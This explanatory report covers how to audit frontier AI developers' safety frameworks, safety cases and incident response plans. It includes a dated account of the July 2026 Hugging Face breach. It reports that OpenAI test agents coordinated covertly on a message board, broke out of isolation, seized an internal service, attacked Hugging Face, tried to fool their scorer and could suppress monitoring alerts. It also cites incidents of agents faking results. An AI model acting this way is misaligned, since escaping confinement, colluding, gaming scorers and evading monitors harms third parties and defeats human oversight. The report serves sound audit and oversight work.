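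General risk-management standards are useful for the parts of an AI developer's framework that resemble any other company's. OpenAI cites ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organization, as an influence on its Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard, according to Homewood and colleagues. An auditor can learn from such a certificate that the company assigns responsibilities and corrects faults in an organized way. Neither standard specifies how much help with a pathogen is too much, so a certificate cannot replace a judgment about thresholds.

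### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, made the most detailed attempt to grade the frameworks. They derived their 65 criteria from a risk-management framework, published by Campos and colleagues earlier in 2025, that adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They chose a demanding benchmark to measure how far AI developers are from industries with decades of practice, and they expected low scores.

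The criteria fall into four groups. Risk identification covers finding risks and working out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the developer will accept and which measurements would show that the risk has reached that limit. Risk treatment covers the protections, and risk governance covers who decides, who challenges the decision and who checks it. Each criterion has a checklist. To score well on "risk tolerance", for instance, a framework has to state the most risk the developer will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or as a scenario.

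Stelling and colleagues scored each framework at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may" than for "we will". One researcher first scored three of the groups of criteria and another scored governance, then two more reviewed every score for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so an auditor can check any of them.

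Each group counts for a quarter of the total. Within a group, the researchers weighted each criterion by how much they judged it to matter. On a few criteria, a developer could earn full marks in either of two ways, such as by testing its models well itself or by having outsiders test them well.

| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
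| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
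| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

A developer that copied the best provision from its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where AI developers could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and airlines have long had. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores on risk analysis may instead occur because nobody has yet worked out good methods. An adequacy reviewer could reasonably be stricter about a missing risk committee than about a missing probability estimate.

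The ranking depends on weighting the four groups equally. If governance is left out and the other three groups are averaged, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic by 33 percent to 29, Meta and Google DeepMind tie at 23, and G42 drops from third place to fifth. A regulator that used these totals to decide whom to audit first would partly be acting on the researchers' view of how much governance should count.

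Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis and evaluation the weakest area. It has the lowest combined best score, although the median for risk identification is a point lower. No developer stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. No framework scored above 10 percent on numerical standards for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent, mostly because developers described research they hoped to do.

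G42 scored highest on external audit, at 90 percent, for promising annual audits of its compliance and outside expert advice on its assessments. Anthropic scored 75 percent for promising a third-party compliance review about once a year, but it limited the review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under that limit, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had assessed its safeguards before a release without asking whether they worked. OpenAI scored 50 percent. It required outside checks of its security and stress tests of its safeguards, but did not promise an audit of whether it follows its framework. Cohere scored 25 percent, and Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10 percent.

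Internal audit was rarer still. Seven developers scored zero, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so a high score for external audit did not mean the public would learn what the auditor found.

G42's 90 percent score is worth rechecking independently because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Anthropic's scores are for the May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026, so an auditor should not use them to describe the current policy.

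### What scores for published text leave out

Stelling and colleagues graded only the published frameworks, so they could not tell whether a developer does more than it publishes, or less. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results in its framework.

They also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A developer could score well for having a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. It could also score well for promising a third-party audit even if it then hired an auditor without the expertise to find anything.

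Some criteria reward wording more than others do. xAI scored 50 percent on the tone set by its leaders, partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security". An auditor could hardly test that statement. Amazon earned the highest score for security measures, 74 percent, with nearly three pages of detail that named specific encryption standards. The length may also have raised its score, but an auditor can check whether Amazon uses the encryption. An auditor who borrows criteria from a study like this one should keep those where evidence could show that a developer's claim is false.

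Sixteen of the 65 top scores went to companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider to be at the frontier. They suggest that the leading developers could learn from the others, but also that companies with less capable models can promise more because they are less likely to have to act on their promises. Public grades encourage developers to promise more, but legal penalties for broken promises discourage this. The easiest way for a company to respond to both pressures is to write at length about what it already does.

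The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains, many of them about practices outside the frameworks. Such indexes can cover a developer's safety research and model cards, so they are better at detecting a company whose framework is well written but whose conduct is poor. However, an overall grade mixes the framework with everything else, so a compliance auditor can't use it as the benchmark for a plan. The index is more useful to an adequacy reviewer, who can consult it for practices the framework omits.

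These differences in scope produce different rankings. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. The institute's index also rates Google DeepMind higher. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring deployed models, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Both results could be right if Meta's document is more explicit but Google DeepMind's practice is better.

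Graders can also disagree about the same passage. METR does not list xAI among the developers with conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI's policy on halting 50 percent, the joint highest score, because xAI said it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The assessments differ partly because METR treats halting development and halting deployment as separate elements, while the study combines them in one criterion. Averaging the two assessments would hide this difference, so an auditor should go back to the sentence in the framework and decide what it commits the developer to do.

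### Three ways of making a framework checkable

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess compliance with a framework. The reviewer can check compliance against the text as written, turn the text into controls and check whether the developer has implemented each one, or turn it into processes and check whether each has reached a target level of maturity.

Using the framework's text as it stands takes the least work, and Homewood and colleagues suggest it for a minimal review. It works when the developer has written something specific. For example, Naver commits to evaluating its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, which a reviewer can check against a list of models and test dates. It works badly for a phrase like "sufficiently minimized", because a developer can nearly always argue that its actions were sufficient.

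Controls take more work to write, but they let the reviewer reach a definite finding on each point. Homewood and colleagues recommend a light set of controls for a more ambitious review and a full set for a comprehensive one.

With maturity levels, the reviewer rates how reliably the developer carries out a process. At the lowest level, staff might test safeguards only when someone remembers. Higher up, they might follow a written procedure for every release, and at the top they might also record which attacks the tests missed and improve the procedure. Maturity levels suit work that depends on expert judgment, where a yes-or-no control would be crude, and they give some indication of how the next release will go. But a developer with a mature process can still decide to release a dangerous model. None of the three packages that Homewood and colleagues suggest uses maturity levels. For a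 first audit, controls are probably the better choice, because a reader can see exactly what the developer did and did not do.

### One vague commitment as four controls

OpenAI promises to hold back a High-capability model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". The rest of its framework contains some material an auditor can use to check this promise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves a threat model for each risk, describing how the AI model could contribute to severe harm. The framework also names three aims for safeguards against misuse: resisting jailbreaks, detecting harmful use and restricting access to trusted users. OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk is left.

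Suppose the model is one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. An auditor might propose these controls, which are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI:

| Control | Evidence that would satisfy it | Evidence that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Before safeguard tests begin, the Safety Advisory Group approves a pass mark, such as expert testers getting usable help in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts | An approval record that predates the first result, and the threat model behind the figure | A pass mark that staff wrote once they knew the results |
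| Testers who do not report to the launch team test the version due for release, and it meets the pass mark | Full test logs, including failures, and identifiers that match the tested version to the released one | A slide summarizing tests of an earlier version |
| The release system blocks the model until leadership records its decision and names the person accepting the remaining risk | A system record from before the launch, and a trial in which the auditor watches the system refuse an unapproved model | An email from after the launch saying that everyone had agreed |
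| Staff repeat the tests whenever the model or its safeguards change materially | Test dates that match a change log, for changes the auditor picks | A policy stating that staff repeat the tests |

OpenAI could fairly object that it never promised a pass mark of 1 in 100. An auditor who chose that number would be deciding how much risk is acceptable, which belongs in an adequacy review. The auditor should instead ask the developer for its own pass mark before looking at any results, check compliance with it, and comment on whether it is strict enough only if the mandate allows. If the developer refuses to set one, the auditor should report that nobody can determine whether it kept the commitment, since a finding of compliance would be misleading.

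The auditor and the developer should agree on the list of controls before the review starts. The list should show which controls follow directly from the framework and which are the auditor's interpretation. Otherwise, a developer that fails a control will dispute the interpretation, and readers of the report will not be able to tell who is right.

A developer could also pass all four and still release a dangerous model, because controls make a commitment checkable but can't correct a mistake in the reasoning behind it. For example, the testers might be less skilled than a determined attacker, or the threat model might omit the most likely route to a weapon.

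### When the benchmark changes or falls behind

A developer can make its framework easier to comply with by rewriting it. In February 2025 xAI published a draft that committed it to external testing of its safeguards and included specific capability thresholds. It released Grok 4 in July, and the model's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, dated August, omitted those thresholds and the commitment to external testing. An auditor who used only the August version would find no breach of the thresholds or the testing commitment.

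Google DeepMind's changes were subtler. Version 2.0 of its framework had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 drops the 2x figure and compares with "historical rates" instead. It also replaces three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can simplify its public text while improving its internal practice, but that outsiders can't tell whether this has happened unless the company publishes its reasons. In February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, it did publish extensive reasons, which critics can dispute.

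The auditor should judge each decision against the version of the framework in force on the day it was made. The report can also list every commitment that the developer removed or softened during the audit period, next to any releases shortly before or after the change. Listing them doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate, so it fits within a compliance audit.

Some frameworks can become weaker without being edited. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" an attack, so a competitor's release of a similar model could take Meta's model below the threshold. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. If every developer measures itself against the others, standards can fall everywhere while each company remains compliant. However,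 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage, and this concern is real. When a developer relies on a clause that depends on competitors' models, the auditor should ask for a dated record of which model it used for comparison and how it compared the two.

Published guidance can also fall behind what developers do. In August 2026, eWeek reported that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the extra computing cost of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. An auditor who checked only the old rules might have missed this monitoring, one of OpenAI's most expensive safeguards. When OpenAI brought in outside assessors in November, it told NPR that no standards exist for that kind of work, according to *OpenAI announces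 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

In September OpenAI said it would work with other frontier laboratories on industry-led standards, with or without government support, and it endorsed the two California bills on certifiers and auditors. The laboratories know more about their systems than anyone else, so their standards will probably be more current than a government's, but they would then be audited against standards they wrote themselves. An auditor could treat an industry standard as a minimum and note every point on which the EU Code or the developer's own framework is stricter.

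### Safety cases as an alternative to a checklist

These benchmarks are all, in effect, lists, whereas a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a claim, explains why it follows from narrower claims, and gives evidence for each of those. The reviewer looks for weaknesses in the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

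Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument:

- the system is unable to cause a catastrophe
- control measures would prevent a catastrophe even if the system tried to cause one
- the system is trustworthy, so it would not cause a catastrophe although it could
- credible AI advisors judge the system to be safe, which would matter only for systems much more powerful than those of 2024

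Evidence for inability comes mostly from capability tests and depends on testers having brought out everything the model can do. As models improve, the inability argument stops working and the developer has to rely on control or trustworthiness, for which evidence is harder to get.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a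 model acted against its developer's intentions.

By November, OpenAI was writing that outside assessments would complement "our safety cases", in a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes different protections for research, internal use and public release. A reviewer should therefore ask which stage a safety case covers, since good evidence that a model is safe in a sealed research environment may be of little value once millions of people can use the model.

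One of the outside assessors, Apollo Research, is examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, which it calls subversion. It will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion
- strong tests do not bring out subversion
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use
- the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable

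A developer that established three of these four claims would score 75 percent on a checklist, but in a safety case the result depends on which claim failed. If a model's reasoning would not be detectable, the absence of observed subversion in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence, because a model that hid its intentions well would produce the same record. Even if all four claims were true, a person might still be able to misuse the model to make a weapon, so the developer would need a separate argument to address that risk.

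The main advantage of a safety case is this attention to how claims depend on each other. A safety case also puts the burden of explanation on the developer and can address a risk that no checklist mentions. Its main disadvantage is that a skilled writer can make a weak argument persuasive, and the reviewer needs enough expertise to notice what is missing. Reviewers may also disagree about the same case, which makes it a poor basis for a fine. A regulator could sensibly use controls to decide whether the developer did what it promised and a safety case to decide whether that was enough.

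So far, the frameworks provide little material for such cases. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer had shown in advance that its safeguards would keep risk below a stated limit. Only Google DeepMind explicitly recognized that its safeguards against loss of control rest on assumptions, but it did not set out the assumptions behind each safeguard.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the whole industry to have to make this kind of argument. They have proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A reviewer would have to judge a case before the more capable model existed, using evidence from earlier models. The developer's predictions could easily be wrong, so the case should state which test results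 would stop the training run and who has the authority to stop it.

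## Checking an incident response plan on paper and in practice

A safety framework mostly deals with decisions a developer can take its time over, such as whether a model is ready for release. An incident response plan covers the hours after something goes wrong, when staff have incomplete information and may disagree about how serious the problem is. An auditor can't tell from even a well-written plan whether the person named in it would answer the phone at five on a Sunday morning. The auditor should therefore read the plan, then look for evidence that people have used it in an exercise or a real incident.

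### Guidance for reading the plan

The usual starting point for checking a plan is cybersecurity guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61, on incident response, in April 2025. Its recommendations follow the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An auditor can use them to check that the plan assigns roles, that staff have a way to sort and record incidents, and that someone decides when recovery begins. NIST leaves the details to each organization, so the guidance sets no deadlines for a developer to meet. It also covers cybersecurity in general, where an organization is usually defending itself against an outsider. An AI developer's own model can be the source of an attack, and the guidance has no criteria for deciding when a model's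 behaviour has become an incident.

RAND's 2025 report covers loss of control, meaning situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. RAND recommends that developers write well-defined escalation protocols, hold regular training exercises and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs. An auditor can therefore cite the report to justify asking for a threshold, but has to get the threshold from the developer.

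The most specific incident response guidance for generative AI may be a set of guidelines that a Chinese national standards committee issued in September 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in November 2025) describes them. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. The paper's own proposal, that China should require safety frameworks, mostly concerns prevention and monitoring. Zhang and colleagues compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. Someone auditing an incident response plan will therefore find little in the paper about how good a response has to be.

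### The parts of a plan, in the order of an incident

The entry on detection should list the signals that count as warnings, the systems the developer monitors for them, and how long an alert may take to reach a person. A promise to "monitor for misuse" is weak because it may cover only customers. In July 2026, during an internal research test, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its monitoring of models' written reasoning had until then focused on internal coding work, not research. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something concerning. An auditor should ask which workloads are still not monitored.

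Monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's attorney general notes in the complaint over the attack that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. A plan should therefore include an alarm for when a monitor stops reporting. It should also include a way for outside news to reach responders. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories of the EU Code commit to tracking media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to letting users and third parties report incidents.

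Severity grades determine the rest of the response, so they should depend on events that staff can observe. "An agent obtained a password it was not given" is a usable criterion, whereas "high impact" could lead staff to argue about its meaning in the middle of an incident. Grades should not depend on whether the model seems to mean harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). A plan that graded incidents by apparent malice would have given this attack one of its lowest grades.

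The plan should specify who is told about each grade of incident, how soon, and what happens if they don't respond. "Escalate to leadership as appropriate" leaves those decisions to an engineer who may be tired. OpenAI's new rule is better. If the teams on call cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Because "expected to" is softer than "must", an auditor should look for cases where staff did not pause and check the reasons they recorded. OpenAI was also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds, and an auditor should check whether it works yet.

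The plan should give a named role the authority to stop a system, with deputies who cover every hour of the week. It should list the systems that person can stop, since authority over a public product may not extend to a training run, and it should say that they don't need anyone else's approval. The person also needs the technical permissions to stop those systems. A plan is weak here if it names a committee that can only recommend a pause, or an executive who may be unreachable. Stopping a large training run by mistake can be expensive, and a person who expects to be blamed will hesitate, so the plan should make clear that a stop in good faith will not count against anyone. An auditor can learn a lot by asking when someone last used the authority.

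Containment needs a separate procedure for each place where a model runs. Rolling back to an earlier version helps when the public product is at fault, but it does nothing about agents in a research test or passwords that an agent has already copied. The claim that a company "maintains the ability to roll back" is therefore weak even if it is true. An adequate containment entry covers public products, internal use, training and testing, and for each it gives a target time and the time staff took when they last tried the procedure. It also specifies how responders preserve evidence, because the fastest way to shut down a system can erase the record of what happened.

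To secure a model's weights during an incident, staff need more than the usual encryption. They need an inventory of every copy, including checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) and models derived from the one at fault, and a way to cut off access to all of them and replace the keys. The plan should cover the possibility that a copy has already left the company. To test the inventory, an auditor can choose an old checkpoint and ask staff to find every copy of it.

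Legal deadlines for notifying the authorities differ between jurisdictions, so the plan should name the person who decides that the reporting period has begun and list a contact for each authority. It should also cover notifying affected third parties. A developer that promises only to "notify as required by law" may not tell a victim soon enough for it to change its passwords. The EU Code is a useful benchmark for what reports to authorities should contain. Reports under the Code include the chain of events, the harm, the affected parties, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis, with updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved.

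The plan should set specific conditions for restarting after an incident, which "Resume once the incident is resolved" does not do. Somebody who does not depend on the test results or the launch date should confirm that the developer has dealt with the cause. The plan should also name the tools that investigators will use, and staff should already have tried them on realistic material. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. The company used an openly available model on its own machines instead.

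The last entry, on lessons learned, should set a deadline for the review, give each corrective action an owner and require a new test of whatever failed. The review should also cover near misses. xAI says that it "may" carry out a post-mortem, which meets none of these conditions. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants companies to track such cases systematically and have independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. An auditor can pick one corrective action from the last review and check whether anyone completed it.

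### What developers have said about their own readiness

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked developers which emergency measures they had in place. All the answers in the table are self-reported. "Not claimed" means the company did not select the option, which is weaker than a denial.

| Measure | Zhipu AI, July 2025 | xAI, July 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), November 2025 |
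|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide rollback within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Yes | Yes | Able to roll back, and had done so; no time given | Yes |
| Rapid restriction of a model's capabilities, tested in the past year | Yes | Yes | Able to restrict; no test described | Yes |
| Full live emergency drill in the past year | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Written plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster | Yes | Not claimed | Escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations | Yes |
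| 24-hour contacts with government agencies | Yes | Not claimed | Not mentioned | Yes |

Z.ai made the strongest claims, including the only one about a live drill, but the Future of Life Institute found no public plan to check them against. An auditor would want to know the drill's date, scenario and participants. They would also want to know what faults the participants found, because finding none would probably mean the drill was too easy.

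Some outside evidence supports OpenAI's claim about rollback. In 2025 it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become overly flattering, and users could see the change. This shows that rollback works, but not how quickly OpenAI could use it against an attack in progress. OpenAI's description of its plans is harder to interpret. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had formal plans for key areas and "continues to iterate" on protocols specific to AI safety. The institute's November document describes the plans as "including" such protocols. By August 2026 OpenAI was referring to an existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, to which it was adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour by models. An auditor who took the 2025 answers as evidence of a complete plan would therefore have missed the lack of a protocol that OpenAI later found it needed.

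Another survey question was whether companies had a written policy of notifying an outside body if testing showed a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Zhipu said it would tell a regulator. OpenAI and xAI said they had no such policy. In November the institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. California's reporting duty took effect less than two months later, so these findings may be out of date, which is a reason to ask again.

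### Table-top exercises, live drills and unannounced tests

In a table-top exercise, a facilitator gathers the people named in the plan and describes an incident in stages, and they say what they would do at each one. It takes a few hours and doesn't interrupt operations. It is good at exposing disagreements, such as two executives who each believe the other can order a shutdown, or a lawyer who wants to delay a notice that the security team would send at once. These problems are hard to find by reading the plan, because each person can take the same sentence to support their own view. However, the exercise doesn't test whether participants can do what they say they would, such as cut off a model's network access in ten minutes.

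*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes scenarios that an auditor could adapt for a table-top exercise, although the paper is about the US government's readiness. In one, a company's tests show that its model can find flaws in the software that confines it. The company fears that a competitor will overtake it if it stops using the model, and worried employees don't know whom to contact. An auditor could pause the scenario there and ask who in the room has the authority to suspend the model, and what they would tell the employees.

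In a live drill, staff carry out the plan's steps on the real systems or a close copy. They page the people on duty, revoke access, restore an earlier model and contact the authorities' test lines, while the auditor times each step. Drills reveal expired permissions, scripts that no longer run and backups that nobody can find. They cost more and can disrupt a service, so a developer may prefer to rehearse on a small copy of its systems. That is a reasonable start, but the time it takes to stop ten machines may not predict how long it would take to stop ten thousand.

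Staff usually know about a live drill in advance, so the right people are awake and the most experienced engineer is available. An unannounced test removes that advantage. For example, with the consent of a few senior managers, an auditor could run a harmless program that tries to make a forbidden network connection from a research environment at five on a Sunday morning. The auditor can then measure how long it takes for a monitor to raise the alert, for a person to acknowledge it, for someone to decide to stop the program, and for the program to stop. If the whole response takes four hours, the separate times show whether the developer needs a better monitor or a better duty roster.

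During an unannounced test, responders who believe the attack is real may call the police, shut down a service that customers depend on or break a working system. If the tests are frequent, staff may start to treat real alerts as tests. A few people therefore need to know about the test and have a way to call it off. The auditor also needs the developer's agreement, because the Illinois Act gives no express right to run exercises. For a first audit, a table-top exercise followed by one timed drill is probably realistic. The contract could then allow an unannounced test at any time during a period of several months later in the year.

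An exercise can show that something is broken, but one good result doesn't prove that the developer will handle the next incident well, particularly if the developer chose the scenario.

### How nuclear regulators grade emergency plans

American nuclear power plants must meet written emergency planning standards and hold regular exercises. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its main emergency planning rules in 1980, the year after the accident at Three Mile Island. They contain sixteen planning standards, including ones on the assignment of responsibility, staffing, notification, training and exercises. Guidance that the Commission published jointly with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) breaks each standard into detailed criteria, so a reviewer can identify exactly where a plan falls short.

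The long-standing rules for large reactors also require each plant to hold a major exercise every two years. The Commission's inspectors judge the operator's performance, and FEMA evaluates the state and local authorities. Evaluators check, for example, whether the operator classified the emergency correctly and alerted state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it. The operator must correct the weaknesses that the exercise reveals. Between exercises, operators report how often their classifications, notifications and recommendations were accurate and on time in drills and real events. A plant that falls below 90 percent gets closer attention. Operators report this figure themselves, but inspectors check it against records.

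The four emergency classes would be the easiest part for an AI developer to copy. Plants tie each class to predefined readings and events, so the person on shift does not have to judge how serious the situation is. The right-hand column below is a hypothetical version for AI agents that a developer is testing.

| Nuclear class | Meaning at a plant | Possible equivalent for AI agents under test |
|---|---|---|
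| Unusual event | Potential reduction in the plant's level of safety | An agent tries to reach a system outside its task and fails |
| Alert | Actual or potential substantial reduction in safety | An agent gains access outside its task, within the developer's own systems |
| Site area emergency | Actual or likely major failure of functions that protect the public | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
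| General emergency | Actual or imminent severe damage to the reactor core, with possible loss of containment | An agent breaks into another organization's systems, or sends model weights outside the company |

Each class would need its own response. For an alert, staff might have to pause the test within 30 minutes, and for a site area emergency they might also have to tell the head of security and preserve all the logs. A developer would want to argue about where to set the thresholds between classes. If the threshold for the lowest class is too low, there will be so many reports that nobody reads them.

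The comparison has limits. Engineers understand how reactors fail and can map the area a release would affect. AI agents can reach a company on another continent as easily as one next door, and the incidents that matter most may be of a kind nobody has listed. Nuclear operators also know the date of their major exercise well in advance, so evaluators see a prepared team. Even so, the nuclear system has two features that the AI frameworks lack: an outside body wrote the criteria, and the operator must repeatedly demonstrate its plan to people who can find fault with it. Wasil and colleagues would borrow a third feature, the resident inspectors whom the Commission stations at plants.

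### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent research model that it never intended to release. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

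METR's investigators focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so most of the response dates in this timeline come from OpenAI itself. Hugging Face's disclosure independently confirms the date it went public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Entry of the plan tested |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access | Detection, escalation |
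| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop | Severity grades, authority to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service. They take it offline | Containment |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | Recovery |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet | Detection |
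| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Detection, containment |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents of unknown origin | Detection through outside reports |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests at 17:37 | Escalation, authority to stop |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test completely | Notifying third parties |
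| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly | Public notification |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI reports the weights locked down by 23 July, stops all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and finds another checkpoint running on 29 July | Securing model weights |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | Lessons learned |

The most important delay is the two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the first compromise of Hugging Face. Detection worked, as a tool raised the alert and responders traced it to the right test. The failure was the on-call staff's decision to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. On the hypothetical scale above, the June activity would have been classed as at least an alert, and the forbidden internet access in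 May as a site area emergency. Either class would have triggered an automatic pause.

A plan can separate expected hacking from the dangerous kind by asking whether the target was part of the task, and the internal service was not part of it. The on-call staff did have some reason not to stop the run. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, and people who run such tests presumably see many false alarms. Stopping the run also might not have prevented the later attack, because the agents got out in July through a different flaw.

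The restart on 7 July tested the entry on recovery. OpenAI had closed the routes the agents used and reported the flaw to the software's supplier, as a good cybersecurity plan would require, but it had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for such routes. Leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, even though an internal team had seen it in use in May. Agents reached the internet again within about a day of the restart. If the plan had barred tests from resuming until someone explained why the agents had attacked the service, the leaders and the internal team might have shared what they knew.

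OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening. METR reports that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons its investigators could not determine. By then, Hugging Face was also responding. No decision by OpenAI contained the attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor could check this claim by replaying the stored records through the monitor, and could also replay records from ordinary tests to see how many false alarms it raises.

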